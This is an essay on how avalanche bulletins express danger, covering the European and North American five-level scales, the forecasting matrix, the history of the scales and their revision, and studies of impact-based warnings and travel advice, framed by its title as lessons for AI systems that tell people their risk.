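# What avalanche danger bulletins can teach AI systems about telling people their risk

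## What an avalanche bulletin says and how its danger level is set

An avalanche bulletin is a daily public forecast of avalanche danger for a mountain region. The warning service that writes it sums up the day's danger as a level from 1 to 5, each with a signal word: 1-Low, 2-Moderate, 3-Considerable, 4-High and 5-Very High (Extreme in North America). Swiss forecasters have published bulletins since the winter of 1945/46. The Alpine countries used separate scales of six to eight levels until the association of European Avalanche Warning Services (EAWS) introduced a common five-level scale in 1993. *The EAWS matrix, a decision support tool* (Müller, Techel and Mitterer, 2025) reports that avalanches killed more than 5,900 people in Europe between 1974 and 2023, or about 118 a year.

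Avalanche forecasters write each bulletin for readers whose plans they don't know. One reader may want to ski a steep north-facing gully, another may want to snowshoe through a forest, and a local official may have to decide whether to close a road. The forecaster has to tell all of them how dangerous the day is. People now ask AI language models similar questions, although they can at least describe their plans to a chatbot. Avalanche forecasters have had about eighty winters of practice at expressing a graded risk to people who then choose their own exposure.

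### Danger and risk

On 21 November 2026, the Swiss government's hazard portal published a one-line avalanche summary for the Wildhorn region (Naturgefahrenportal, 2026). It listed new snow as the problem and a danger level of 4-High above 2,200 metres on slopes facing west through north-east to south-east.

Suppose two skiers read that line. One spends the day on gentle, wooded ground at 1,700 metres, with no steep slopes above, and the other goes alone into a steep north-facing bowl at 2,500 metres. The danger is the same for both, because danger describes what the snowpack in the region could do. Their risk, the chance that they come to harm, is very different because it also depends on exposure (whether and for how long a person is somewhere an avalanche could reach) and vulnerability (how badly that person would fare if caught). The first skier has almost no exposure, while the second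 has a great deal and is also more vulnerable, since nobody is there to dig him out. A companion with a transceiver, a probe and a shovel would lower his vulnerability without changing the danger.

Forecasters deliberately set the danger level without considering how many people might be exposed. The Swiss warning service, SLF, rates the danger the same way for a sunny weekend as for a stormy weekday, and for busy terrain as for empty terrain. SLF's *Avalanche Bulletin Interpretation Guide* (2025) gives the example of an avalanche on a glacier during a snowstorm. If nobody is nearby, there is danger but no risk. The same avalanche on a popular route on a fine Saturday would carry a much greater risk.

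Avalanches also differ from earthquakes and flash floods in that the victims often start them. Slab avalanches, in which a cohesive layer of snow breaks away over a weaker one, cause most avalanche deaths. SLF reports that in more than 90% of cases where a slab buried a snow-sports enthusiast, that person or another member of the group had triggered it. The second skier's choice of slope therefore affects whether an avalanche happens.

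### The five levels

The table below condenses the technical descriptions in EAWS's *Determination of the avalanche danger level in regional avalanche forecasting* (2025). A "natural" avalanche releases without human influence. The approximate shares of the winter and of avalanche deaths come from EAWS's *Avalanche Danger Scale*, except the last figure on deaths at level 5, which comes from SLF.

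| Danger level | What forecasters expect | Share of winter | Share of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Low | Almost no places, or at most a few, where avalanches can start; mostly small ones | 20% | 5% |
| 2-Moderate | People can trigger avalanches in a few places, sometimes in some; up to medium size | 50% | 30% |
| 3-Considerable | People can trigger avalanches in some places, sometimes in many; natural ones possible; medium or large | 30% | 50% |
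| 4-High | People can trigger avalanches in many places; natural ones in some or many; large or very large | A few days | 10% |
| 5-Very High | Natural avalanches in many places; very large or extremely large | Very rare | 1% |

For a skier, the step from level 2 to level 3 may matter most. *European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2018), published by Spain's weather agency, AEMET, reproduces the scale's official wording, which distinguishes between low and high "additional loads" on the snow. At 2-Moderate, triggering an avalanche mainly takes a high load, such as several skiers close together, a snowmobile or explosives. At 3-Considerable, a low load can be enough, such as a single skier who rides softly and does not fall.

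The column on deaths reflects both the danger and the number of people who went out, so it cannot show how risky a day at each level is for one person. Researchers have measured that risk separately, and it rises with the level. The share of deaths at 4-High is small partly because forecasters seldom use that level. SLF found that it applied on 2.2% of winter days in the Alps over the ten winters to 2024/25.

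The European scale also has to serve people other than skiers, since road authorities, railway operators and residents of mountain villages all use the Swiss bulletin. This makes 4-High an awkward level, because it covers two situations that pose different risks to roads. In the situation that SLF calls "road high", forecasters expect numerous large and often very large natural avalanches, which can reach roads and occasionally buildings. In "skier high", very large avalanches are unlikely, but people can very easily trigger medium and large ones in many places, so a road may be usable while the slopes above it are deadly.

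North American services adopted the European scale in 1994 with minor adjustments and later replaced it with one that its designers intended only for public communication, as Müller and colleagues note. City and Borough of Juneau's *North American Public Avalanche Danger Scale* puts travel advice directly after the level and before any description of avalanches, so when the level is High, readers first see that travel in avalanche terrain is not recommended. Juneau's version also has a column of advice for developed areas. The European definitions start with the bonding of the snowpack and the likelihood of triggering, and the European services have never agreed on common recommendations to accompany them. EAWS is rewriting the scale and plans to introduce the new version in the winter of 2027/28.

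### How a forecaster arrives at the level

The official wording is too loose to settle every case. At 2-Moderate, the snowpack is only moderately well bonded on "some" steep slopes, and at 3-Considerable, it is moderately to poorly bonded on "many". Müller and colleagues point out that the scale has no clear level for a snowpack that is moderately to poorly bonded on some slopes. European forecasters therefore use a lookup table, the EAWS Matrix, which combines three factors.

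Snowpack stability describes how easily an avalanche starts at a given point. EAWS divides it into four classes: very poor, where avalanches release naturally or at the slightest disturbance; poor, where a single skier can trigger one; fair, where triggering one takes something like explosives; and good, where conditions are stable.

The second factor is the frequency of those weak points across the region: many, some, a few, or none or nearly none.

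Avalanche size is rated from 1 to 5 by destructive potential. A size 1 avalanche is unlikely to bury a person, except in unfavourable terrain. A size 2 avalanche can kill a person, a size 3 can destroy cars and small buildings, and a size 5 can devastate the landscape. The forecaster uses the largest size that could plausibly occur.

The forecaster first assesses how common points with very poor stability are. If there are practically none, she moves on to poor stability, and then to fair. If even the weakest points have good stability, the level is 1-Low regardless of the other factors. Otherwise, she estimates the avalanche size and reads the level from the cell for that combination of stability, frequency and size. Some cells also show an alternative level in brackets.

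Müller and colleagues work through an example. The existing snowpack has no pronounced weak layers. Over the next 24 hours the forecaster expects 40 cm of new snow above the treeline, moderate to strong north-westerly winds, and a rise in temperature from −10 °C to about −3 °C. She identifies two problems:

- The wind will pile snow into slabs on eastern and southern slopes above the treeline, and some of these could release naturally. That is very poor stability, in some places, with avalanches of size 2 or perhaps 3. For size 2 the Matrix gives 3. For size 3 it gives 3, with 4 in brackets.
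- The new snow itself will form slabs that are easy to trigger on slopes of every direction. That is poor stability, in many places, at size 2, and the Matrix again gives 3. Small slides of loose snow will also be common (very poor, many, size 1), but these only reach 2, with 3 in brackets.

The region gets the highest of these levels, 3-Considerable. A forecaster who expected the wind to build large slabs could still defend 4-High, because the Matrix only narrows the choice and she makes the final decision.

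Nobody can measure avalanche danger directly, so in 2022 EAWS asked forecasters across Europe to assign a level to each of the table's 45 combinations without discussing it with colleagues. The 60 replies, together with earlier versions from the working group and two studies of Swiss data, made 76 responses from 12 countries. The median response became the main level in each cell, and in 27 cells the responses varied enough to justify a second level. Agreement was almost complete at the two extremes of the table (97% and 99%), but for the large wind slabs in the example above, 34% of forecasters preferred a level other than 3. After operational tests over three winters, EAWS removed the second level from four cells where forecasters had settled on one in practice, leaving about half the cells with two.

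Inconsistent danger levels probably come more from the inputs than from the table. Müller and colleagues think the main obstacle to consistency is that forecasters estimate the three factors differently. Frequency is the hardest factor to determine. It is defined as a percentage of all points in avalanche terrain, but forecasters have to infer it from sparse data, and the percentages that correspond to words such as "many" depend on the method. EAWS cites one analysis of stability tests, in which a person loads an isolated block of snow until it fails. In that analysis, "many" meant that more than 20% of the tests showed very poor stability. In an unpublished analysis of natural avalanches mapped around Davos over 15 years, "many" began when 2.2% of the potential release areas had produced an avalanche. EAWS warns against comparing such figures directly, which is a good reason not to translate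 "many" into a probability.

A danger level comes with no stated probability, so its calibration cannot be checked directly. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of an avalanche on each of 100 days, avalanches occur on about 30 of them.

### What the reader sees

All EAWS members arrange their bulletins in the order set out in the EAWS *Information Pyramid*, from the most general information to the most detailed. The danger level comes first, followed by the locations where the danger is greatest, the avalanche problem, a written description of the danger, and information on the snowpack and the weather.

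The locations make up the core zone, the elevations and slope directions (aspects) to which the published level applies. A slope must match both the elevation and the aspect to be in the core zone. Ski tourers customarily assume the danger is one level lower on slopes outside it. By that rule, a north-facing slope at 1,800 metres in the Wildhorn region would have counted as 3-Considerable on the November day described above. SLF considers the rule reliable for planning, with exceptions. Conditions change gradually across the boundary, often over about 200 metres of elevation in either direction, and just as gradually from one aspect to the next. At every danger level, most fatal accidents happen inside the core zone.

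The avalanche problem identifies the type of instability. EAWS's *Avalanche Problems* defines five, and they call for quite different behaviour:

- **New snow** is easy to recognise and usually settles within a few days, so the advice is to wait.
- **Wind slabs** form mostly on sheltered slopes, in gullies and behind ridges. In good visibility a trained skier can often spot them and go around.
- **Persistent weak layers** lie within the old snowpack, often deep down, and can last for weeks or months. They are very hard to detect in the field, and a fracture can spread a long way from the person who set it off. EAWS recommends staying off large, steep slopes.
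- **Wet snow** depends on melting and rain. After a clear, cold night conditions are usually favourable in the morning and deteriorate during the day, which makes timing important.
- **Gliding snow** means that the whole snowpack slides on smooth ground. People hardly ever trigger these avalanches and nobody can predict the moment of release, so the advice is to keep away from the cracks that often open beforehand.

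A skier can therefore need to act very differently on two days that are both rated 3-Considerable. Careful observation helps a lot with fresh wind slabs, but a persistent weak layer may show no visible signs. SLF expects more deaths from persistent weak layers than from other avalanche problems at the same danger level.

None of these layers describes an individual slope. According to EAWS's *Standards*, the danger level applies to a region of at least 100 square kilometres. It describes a region because one of the three factors forecasters use to determine it is how common weak points are across an area. Even at 2-Moderate, some places have poor or very poor stability, and the forecaster does not know which. The data are also too sparse for a finer forecast. SLF's observers examine the layers of the snowpack twice a month at around 80 sites across the Swiss Alps. SLF leaves users to work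 out what the regional level means for the slope in front of them, using the map, the weather and signs in the snow.

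## The case for one simple danger rating

A simple danger rating helps readers who are in a hurry or have little training. It sits at the top of the information pyramid, so a hurried reader can stop after seeing a number, a colour and a signal word. A snowshoer with no training may not know what a persistent weak layer is, and she may struggle to pick out north-east slopes on a map. But she can see that her region was yellow yesterday and is orange today, and put off the trip. *A user perspective on the avalanche danger scale* (Morgan, Haegeli and colleagues, 2023) found in a large North American survey that recreationists with less training rely more on the rating.

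The number, the colour and the word partly repeat each other, which helps because each fails for different people. Müller, Techel and colleagues (2024), in *Bringing the European Avalanche Danger Scale to the 21st Century*, point out that "danger level 4" means nothing to someone who has never seen the scale, while "High" means something straight away. A tourist who can't read the local language needs the number or the colour instead. Bernhard Zenke and Thomas Feistl, a former and a current head of Bavaria's warning service, wrote a short history of the scale for the proceedings of an Austrian avalanche symposium (ZAMG, *Tagungsband des 4. internationalen Lawinensymposiums Graz 2021*, 2021). They write that the common scale, together with maps and icons, soon let people across Europe understand a bulletin's main message even without knowing the language.

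A shared scale also lets other people base decision rules on it. Zenke and Feistl credit it for the success of the simple rules that mountain instructors began to teach, such as Stop or Go and the SnowCard, which relate the day's danger level to the steepness of a slope. Such rules would be of little use to a skier if the next valley used a different scale.

Five levels may be about as many as the public can use. Müller and colleagues suggest that less experienced users would struggle to remember a more detailed scale, and note that warnings for other natural hazards often have fewer levels. MeteoAlarm, which gathers weather warnings from across Europe, uses four colours. Avalanche services that also publish through MeteoAlarm have no common rule for converting five levels into four, so they lose the benefit of a shared scale there.

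### How Europe and North America came to share a scale

European forecasters took ten years to agree on a common danger scale. They began discussing one in 1983, the year they founded a joint working group in Munich. Zenke and Feistl explain that the services saw avalanche danger differently because they had different jobs. Governments had often set up a service after a disaster, so some forecasters thought mainly about villages, others about ski areas, and the newer services about recreation. Their scales differed in the number of levels and in what the words meant. The forecasters adopted the five levels in April 1993, at Wildbad Kreuth in Bavaria, initially for the Alps and the Pyrenees only.

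Their definitions rested on expert opinion, and Müller and colleagues found little documentation of the process. Dennis and Moore (1996), in *Evolution of Public Avalanche Information*, report that the scale originally had one column of recommendations for roads and residential areas and another for off-piste and backcountry activities. At least some countries dropped these columns early on because the services could not agree on how to use them.

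North American forecasters had already tried doing without a scale. In the early 1970s, some US bulletins warned that conditions were "about as bad as they can get" and that people should stay out of the mountains until further notice. Dennis and Moore recall that such messages got attention but taught readers little about why avalanches were likely or when the danger might ease. In 1978, forecasters from the main US centres met in Seattle and settled on four levels: Low, Moderate, High and Extreme. Over the following years they increasingly wrote "moderate to high" for days between those two levels, which in effect added a fifth level before the European one reached them.

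Canada adopted the five-level scale in 1994. Its two main providers of public avalanche information had been using different terms, one rating the stability of the snow and the other the hazard, and adopting a new scale from abroad meant the Canadian Avalanche Centre didn't have to choose between them. US forecasters took longer, mostly because they objected to calling the middle level "Considerable". Some asked whether high danger isn't also considerable, and whether a change from High to Considerable really implies a decrease. They planned to adopt the five levels in the winter of 1996/97 but call the middle one "Moderate to High". The Canadians replied that they had received only a handful of inquiries about "Considerable" in its first season, and US centres eventually adopted the word too.

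### The 2010 revision and the test of its wording

After some fifteen years of using the scale, North American forecasters knew its weaknesses. In *The North American Public Avalanche Danger Scale*, Statham, Haegeli and colleagues (2010) single out days when an avalanche is unlikely but would be very serious, which the old definitions did not clearly cover. On a slope with a deep weak layer, for example, most skiers may cross without incident before one of them releases the whole slope. *The New and Improved Avalanche Danger Scale*, from Montana's Gallatin National Forest Avalanche Center, gives a similar account and adds that the old scale gave too much weight to probability compared with consequences, and that words like "probable" confused people.

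The revision began in 2005 as an attempt to improve the wording, but the group soon found an "almost complete absence of formal underpinnings" for the scale. In 2007 it expanded the project to define hazard, danger and risk and work out a method for assessing danger before revising the scale as a tool for public communication. The revised scale, which kept the same five signal words, came into use across Canada and the United States in the winter of 2010/11. SnoWest (2010), a snowmobiling magazine, told its readers to expect more definite travel advice, typical avalanche sizes and the icons that European services already used.

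The polling company Ipsos Reid tested the new definitions in an online survey in 2009. Morgan and colleagues report that when recreationists saw the new descriptions alone, they chose more cautious terrain for a day rated Considerable than people did with the old definitions. When the survey showed the descriptions together with the signal words, the extra caution disappeared.

The most likely explanation is that readers already had an idea of what "Considerable" meant and gave it more weight than the new text. This gives some support to a simple rating, since it suggests that people respond to the short label. But it also means that a better explanation can't easily make up for a badly chosen word. That matters most at level 3, the level with the most deaths. The survey recorded what people said they would do, so it cannot show how they would have behaved on a mountain.

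### What five levels leave out

The main drawback of a short scale is lost information, and in practice forecasters mostly use only part of the scale. Swiss forecasters use the lowest three of the five levels about 98% of the time. Across Europe, 2-Moderate and 3-Considerable often account for around 80% of winter days. By EAWS's figures for how often each level occurs, someone who always assumed 2-Moderate without reading the bulletin would be right about half the time.

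Those two middle levels are also hard to tell apart. Müller and colleagues examined the choices that forecasters at 15 warning services recorded in the winter of 2022/23. The most common combination was poor stability in some places, with medium-sized avalanches at 2-Moderate and large ones at 3-Considerable. Typical days at the two levels therefore differed only in avalanche size, although the official definitions also distinguish the levels by how easily people can trigger an avalanche. A reader who sees the level change from 2 to 3 cannot know which factor changed.

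The numbers 1 to 5 also look like equal steps, although avalanche danger rises roughly exponentially from one level to the next. Most of the recreationists whom Morgan and colleagues surveyed perceived the steps as equal. Müller and colleagues therefore proposed considering whether to remove the numbers. Without them, travellers would lose a label that needs no translation, and English speakers would have to work out whether Considerable is above or below High.

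Words such as "many" are imprecise for both readers and forecasters. Schweizer, Techel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Charakteristiken der Gefahrenstufen* that "many" mosquitoes means thousands, while "many" bears might mean five.

Even with shared danger levels, forecasters and practitioners at the 2025 assembly of European warning services still disagreed about where a level applies, according to the EAWS (2025) summary. In the Swiss view, it applies in the core zone, with the usual one-level reduction outside. Others, including some in Germany, hold that it applies to the whole region and that the core zone marks only the most dangerous places. If a bulletin gives 3-Considerable with a core zone on northern slopes, a skier heading for a southern slope would plan for level 2 under the Swiss reading and level 3 under the other. Both countries use the same number and colour, so nothing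 would alert her to the difference.

A defender of the simple rating can answer that the missing detail is further down the bulletin, and that the level only has to give people a sensible starting point. This is a good answer for people who read on, but a weaker one for untrained readers, who are the main reason to keep the rating simple and the most likely to stop at the top. Adding levels has its own risk, however. When alpine clubs asked the 2025 assembly for finer subdivisions in every country, as Switzerland already has, Feistl replied that nobody had defined them clearly enough to introduce them uniformly. He and others feared that each country would set its own criteria and undo some of the standardisation that users value.

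### Europe rewrites its definitions

EAWS has chosen to keep the five levels and change their wording. The current text is both a technical definition for forecasters and an explanation for the public. Under the proposal, forecasters would get a technical description of each level, based on the terms in the EAWS Matrix, and the public would get plainer wording with travel advice. The North American scale already separates the two.

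The table below compares the current public wording for 3-Considerable with the wording in *Proposal of the updated European Avalanche Danger Scale*.

| | Current wording | Proposed wording |
|---|---|---|
| General conditions | "The snowpack is moderately to poorly bonded on many steep slopes" | "Critical avalanche conditions" |
| Triggering | Possible "even from low additional loads", particularly on the steep slopes indicated in the bulletin | "Avalanches can easily be triggered in some places" |
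| Natural avalanches | In certain situations, some large ones and in isolated cases very large ones | Possible in some places |
| Size | Large or very large, with no explanation of what that means | Large enough to kill people and sometimes to damage a small building |
| Travel advice | None | "Cautious route-finding and conservative decision-making are essential" |

Readers don't need to know what bonding or an additional load is to understand the proposed wording. It also describes avalanche size by what an avalanche can do. The number of places where people can easily trigger avalanches increases in simple steps, from "some" at level 3 to "many" at level 4, although the mosquito problem remains. A separate column gives recommendations to public safety authorities, so the proposal would restore the two kinds of advice that the services failed to agree on in the 1990s.

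The proposed public text for level 3 is also less specific about where the danger is. It refers only to "places", whereas the current text refers to steep slopes, which its notes define as steeper than about 30 degrees, and directs the reader to the slopes indicated in the bulletin. A beginner might find the proposed text easier to read and still not know which places to avoid.

Level 5 would change most visibly. Its signal word would become "Extreme", as in North America. The working groups wanted to colour it black, but the services rejected this in June 2025 and voted for dark red. They accepted the rest of the proposal for consultation, which EAWS planned to run from September 2025 to April 2026.

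In early 2026, the services invited the public to comment through a ten-minute survey in English, German, French and Italian. EAWS (2026) explained in the invitation that the descriptions had hardly changed since the days of fax machines and teletext, and that people with little prior knowledge should see immediately that a higher level means greater danger. It especially encouraged beginners to take part, but they may be the hardest group to reach this way, because people who already follow warning services are more likely to see the invitation.

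EAWS scheduled the final vote for an online assembly at the end of October 2026, with introduction planned for the winter of 2027/28.

The Ipsos Reid result suggests that the new wording may not make readers more cautious. At level 3, European readers would see a better description next to the same signal word, and that combination produced no extra caution in 2009. But the new text will include explicit travel advice, and readers in most of Europe will see a signal word in their own language, such as the German "erheblich", that may carry different associations. EAWS could test the new wording fairly cheaply by showing people the old and new descriptions with the signal word attached, as in a bulletin.

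### Why other warning labels ran into trouble

The US government introduced a five-colour scale for the threat of terrorism in March 2002. It ran from green (Low) to red (Severe), but the national level never fell below yellow. Red was used only once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain to the United States. A traveller who heard that the level was orange learned nothing about who might attack or where, and had little idea what to do differently. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced the colours with alerts that describe a threat and have an expiry date.

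An avalanche danger level is more useful than a level on the terrorism scale, partly because it changes. Forecasters lower it when the snow stabilises, and a skier who sees 4-High can choose a gentler slope or stay at home. Still, as with the terrorism scale, people may stop checking a level that hardly ever changes. When a region stays at 3-Considerable for several weeks, its regular visitors have little reason to look at the rating again, even if the avalanche problem has changed.

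The labels of the US National Weather Service have a different weakness. A watch means that dangerous weather is possible, a warning means that it is happening or about to happen, and an advisory covers less severe weather that still calls for care. A warning therefore differs from a watch mainly in certainty and from an advisory in severity, but the words don't make this clear. After a long review found widespread confusion, the service announced in March 2021 that it would replace "advisory" in its headlines with plain language, no earlier than 2024, and keep the other two terms. But the word was still in use in October 2024, when the service replaced its wind chill advisory with a "cold weather advisory".

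Avalanche forecasters face a similar problem because a danger level combines the likelihood of avalanches with their size. Two days can have the same level even if many small avalanches could be triggered on one and a few large ones on the other.

Australia's fire agencies made the most drastic change. Their old scale had six levels, including Very High, Severe and Extreme in a row, and its presentation varied between states. An ordinary reader could hardly guess whether Severe was worse than Very High, or what to do about either. In September 2022 the whole country adopted four levels, Moderate, High, Extreme and Catastrophic, each with a short instruction. At High, people are told to be ready to act, and at Catastrophic, to leave bushfire risk areas. Days with minimal danger get no rating. The European avalanche proposal also adds an instruction to every level, but it keeps all five levels,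 including the middle two, which look so similar in forecasters' own records.

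## The case for describing impacts and telling people what to do

Australia's fire agencies attached a short instruction to each danger level. Many weather forecasters and warning researchers would go further. They argue that forecasters should tell the public what effects the weather will have and how to stay safe, because people act on consequences and instructions more than on measurements or ratings. Weyrich (2020) argues in *To act or not to act* that a warning has value only when it influences somebody's decision.

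An accurate forecast can still fail. When Typhoon Haiyan struck the Philippines in 2013, the weather agency had warned of the wind and rain accurately and in time. But people in the threatened communities knew little about storm surges, which delayed or prevented evacuations. Swiss experts whom Weyrich interviewed said that people who expect hail often lower their shutters to protect the windows, although hail damages metal shutters more often than glass.

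According to *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (2026), researchers used to judge warnings by how quickly and widely they spread, but have gradually shifted to judging them by whether people take the recommended action in time.

### How forecasters build an impact-based warning

Forecasters traditionally issue a weather warning when they expect a value such as wind speed to cross a threshold. For an impact-based warning, they estimate what the weather will do to people and property. The UK's Met Office has issued impact-based warnings since 2011, using a grid described in *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response* (Taylor, Summers and colleagues, 2023). The grid has four levels for how severe the impacts could be and four for how likely they are. The forecaster chooses a level for each, and the box where the two meet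 gives the warning its colour (yellow, amber or red). Red always means that severe impacts are very likely.

Amber is harder to interpret. It can mean that moderate impacts are likely or that severe ones are possible but unlikely. Someone might cancel a journey that can wait because of moderate impacts, but severe impacts could mean sheltering at home for a long time. News reports and the Met Office's own app typically show only the colour. The full warning has more detail, and the Met Office's *Weather warnings guide* lists sections headed "What to expect" and "What should I do".

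Weyrich adapted two versions of a thunderstorm message from Swiss warnings. The standard version gave a severity category of 4, a period from 2.30 to 6 pm, the region at risk and gusts of more than 120 km/h. Most readers have never measured a gust, so the number means little to them. To explain it, a forecaster has to consider what the wind will hit. It may topple trees in wooded country, endanger boats on a lake with hardly any warning, and disrupt roads and railways. The longer version listed these impacts and advised people, for example, to give up outdoor activities and shelter in a building or a car. For a hiker, "gusts over 120 km/h" could become: "Trees may fall this afternoon. Break off your walk and get into a building or a car before 2.30."

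Met Office forecasters may issue a warning at a lower wind speed where people and infrastructure are more vulnerable. If avalanche forecasters adopted the British method in full, they would have to account for how many people are exposed, and the danger level would rise when a sunny Saturday drew more skiers, even if the snow had not changed. That might help a rescue service, but it would mislead a skier who wants to know about the slope in front of her. Avalanche forecasters can still describe the consequences plainly and give advice, as the proposed European scale does.

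### Experiments on weather warnings

Experiments on impact-based warnings have found clearer effects on people's concern than on their actions. Potter, Kreft and colleagues (2018), in *The influence of impact-based severe weather warnings on risk perceptions*, surveyed 1,364 people in New Zealand about an imaginary storm. Half read a warning based on wind speed and half read one that described impacts. The impact warning made people feel more threatened and concerned and helped them understand the possible effects, but it did not increase how much they intended to act.

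Weyrich, who reviewed this study, adds two details that soften the result. People who read the ordinary warning were more likely to say they would do nothing differently. Most of the protective actions in the survey were also modest, such as securing loose items or driving more carefully, and many people might do these in a storm anyway.

Weyrich and his colleagues ran an experiment in German-speaking Switzerland in late 2017, with 1,121 people. Participants imagined they were hiking in the foothills of the Jura when a thunderstorm warning arrived on their phone. Each person saw one of four versions of the warning, so the researchers could separate the effect of describing impacts from the effect of giving advice. The table shows average agreement with four statements, on a scale from 1 (totally disagree) to 5 (totally agree).

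| Message | I understand the threats | I am concerned for my safety | I know how to change my behaviour | I would interrupt the hike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard warning | 3.92 | 3.34 | 3.83 | 3.86 |
| With advice | 4.21 | 3.54 | 4.17 | 3.95 |
| With impacts | 4.05 | 3.50 | 3.95 | 4.01 |
| With both | 4.29 | 3.74 | 4.26 | 4.22 |

The full message worked best on every measure. It raised the intention to stop hiking by 0.36 points over the standard warning, or a little under 0.4 standard deviations, which is a fairly small effect. Weyrich concludes that advice improves understanding more than impacts do, while impacts increase intended action more. The evidence for the second claim is weak, since the averages for advice alone and impacts alone differ by only 0.06 points. He also argues that his result overrides the one from New Zealand, but both could be right because the two surveys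 asked about different actions.

The experts he interviewed had worried that a longer message would overwhelm people and that very general advice would make the warning look ridiculous. But participants rated the longest version the clearest and most credible.

In the United States, the National Weather Service arranges its impact-based warnings under the headings "Hazard", "Source" and "Impacts", and for some hazards adds tags for the expected damage. Mark Casteel of Penn State University tested its tornado warnings in three experiments, published as *Communicating Increased Risk* (2016). Casteel explains in *Assessing the Influence of Impact Based Tornado Warnings* (2017) that undergraduates played a factory manager and read each warning line by line. At three points they stated how likely they were to shut down the plant and have the employees take shelter. They gave higher likelihoods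 for the impact-based warnings, but only after reading the added text on the hazard, its source and its impacts.

This design links the effect to that passage much more closely than a single question at the end could have. But it doesn't show whether the students responded to the content or simply to a longer warning, and Casteel planned a follow-up with control warnings of the same length. The students were also playing a manager who decides for other people, which may have made them more careful than they would be for themselves.

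*Exploring protective decision‐making in the context of impact‐based flood warnings* found a similar effect on intentions. Participants considered nine imaginary floods, and those who read about impacts said they were more likely to take a particular protective step.

Weyrich describes a tornado survey by Ripberger and colleagues (2014) in which predicting more severe impacts increased people's intention to protect themselves, but only up to a point. In another study, by Perreault and colleagues (2014), deliberately frightening tornado warnings had no effect on people's intentions, and people found ordinary warnings more credible.

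Taylor and colleagues tested how people respond to seeing the judgements behind a British warning. In August 2019 they showed wind warnings to 550 residents of London and of Yorkshire and the Humber. Some saw only the colour, some also read a description of likelihood and severity, and some saw the grid as well. The colour alone had a clear effect. On a five-point scale, the average intention to take protective action rose from 2.8 for yellow to 3.2 for amber and 3.7 for red. But about a quarter of those who saw only colours were more concerned by yellow than by amber.

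The added information made no difference for red warnings. When an amber warning meant likely but moderate impacts, the version with the grid raised average concern from 54 to 61 out of 100. When amber meant severe but unlikely impacts, the description without the grid lowered concern to 46, presumably because the low likelihood reassured people. Neither format raised intentions significantly above those of people who saw only the colour. People may already have got most of what they needed to decide from the colour.

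*The Worst Weather In America* (2026), a more recent experiment, tested pictures instead of text in forecasts of extreme cold in the mountains. It found preliminary evidence that icons summarising the hazards drew more attention to the risks of outdoor activities. The icons did not consistently lead people to use the detailed forecast less, which suggests that a prominent summary need not stop people from reading on, although the participants had an incentive to pay attention. Even the professional observers on the summit of Mount Washington disagreed about how risky the conditions were.

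All of these results concern what people thought or said they would do. *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* (Weyrich, Scolobig and colleagues, 2020) studied real wind warnings sent through a phone app. Adding impacts to the warnings did not change what people reported doing, though the warnings with and without impacts both contained advice.

### Who reads travel advice, and which wording helps

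Avalanche bulletins give instructions as travel advice. For *Travel and terrain advice statements in public avalanche bulletins*, Fisher, Haegeli and Mair (2022) surveyed 2,998 recreationists in Canada and the United States in the spring of 2020. About 91% said they paid a considerable or large amount of attention to the advice. But 82% of respondents had taken at least an introductory avalanche course, and the researchers recruited many respondents through earlier surveys and the warning services' own websites, so the 91% figure is weak evidence about people who rarely open a bulletin.

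The researchers estimated that readers who use the avalanche problem to choose suitable terrain had a 57% chance of giving travel advice a large amount of attention, compared with 42% for those who decide whether to go out from the danger level alone. Professionals were also less likely to give it close attention than people with an introductory course (41% against 57%). The core readers of travel advice are therefore people with some basic training who already think about individual slopes. Readers who stop at the danger level might benefit most from a plain instruction, but they are less likely to give it much attention.

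Americans paid more attention to the advice than Canadians did. Fisher and colleagues suggest its placement as one possible reason but did not test this. Many US services put the advice in a summary near the top of the bulletin, whereas Avalanche Canada kept it on a secondary tab until the winter of 2020/21.

They tested the wording of 18 pieces of advice by writing a second version of each. Eleven pairs differed in the amount of jargon, and seven in whether the advice came with an explanation. Each participant rated three statements and never saw both versions of the same one.

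Removing jargon made the advice easier to understand for people with little training. Among those with an introductory course, the estimated share who found the key phrase easy or very easy to understand rose from 67% to 77%. People with advanced or professional training found both versions about equally easy. Removing jargon did not directly make people rate the advice as more useful, but people who understood a statement better also found it much more useful.

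Adding an explanation directly increased how useful people found the advice. Among people who had taken an introductory course, the estimated share who called it very or extremely useful rose from 47% to 59%. The share rose by about seven percentage points among people with no training and those with advanced training, just short of statistical significance. Professionals found the advice about equally useful with or without an explanation.

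One of the original statements told readers to watch for hard wind slab on alpine features. The longer version added that one sign of it is travel suddenly becoming easier, because your feet or skis sink in less. Among untrained people, the estimated share who felt very or extremely confident of recognising such a slab rose from 17% to 47%. This result comes from a single statement, and nobody checked whether the participants could find a wind slab. If the tip raised their confidence more than their skill, it could lead some onto slopes they would otherwise have avoided.

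A warning can explain a danger without frightening people. Fisher and colleagues cite work by Morss and colleagues (2018) with people affected by Hurricane Sandy. A message that described the impacts produced stronger intentions to evacuate than one that used personal language meant to cause fear, and readers were less likely to think the impact message was overblown.

### Can general advice fit everyone?

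Critics of such advice point out that forecasters don't know their readers' plans. Weyrich's thunderstorm message, for example, told an imaginary hiker to get out of the water if he was swimming and to drive slowly on flooded roads. If an avalanche forecaster advises everyone to avoid steep slopes, a guide may learn nothing new, and a beginner may not realise that a steep slope above a gentle path also matters. Specific advice can also turn out to be wrong, and some weather services leave it out partly to avoid seeming paternalistic.

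Skiers who get used to following instructions may also pay less attention to the snow, or assume that a slope is safe because the bulletin didn't mention it.

Advocates can reply that good travel advice is about terrain and leaves the plan to the reader. A warning about wind slabs behind ridges is useful to anyone who goes near a ridge, and other people can ignore it. If the advice also explains how a hard wind slab feels underfoot, a skier can use her own judgement to look for one in places the forecaster never mentioned.

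This is a better answer to the complaint about fit than to the worry about judgement. Fisher and colleagues asked people how useful the advice seemed, so we cannot tell from their answers whether the advice made them more or less observant. To find out, researchers would have to compare the slopes people choose with and without the advice. In the survey, with other factors held constant, people with the least training tended to find the advice most useful and to understand it least, so some may be relying on instructions they only partly grasp. That is a strong reason to use plain wording and explain the advice. It does little to justify leaving the advice out, because these readers would then have to work out for themselves what the danger level means for a slope.

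## The case for stating probability and uncertainty

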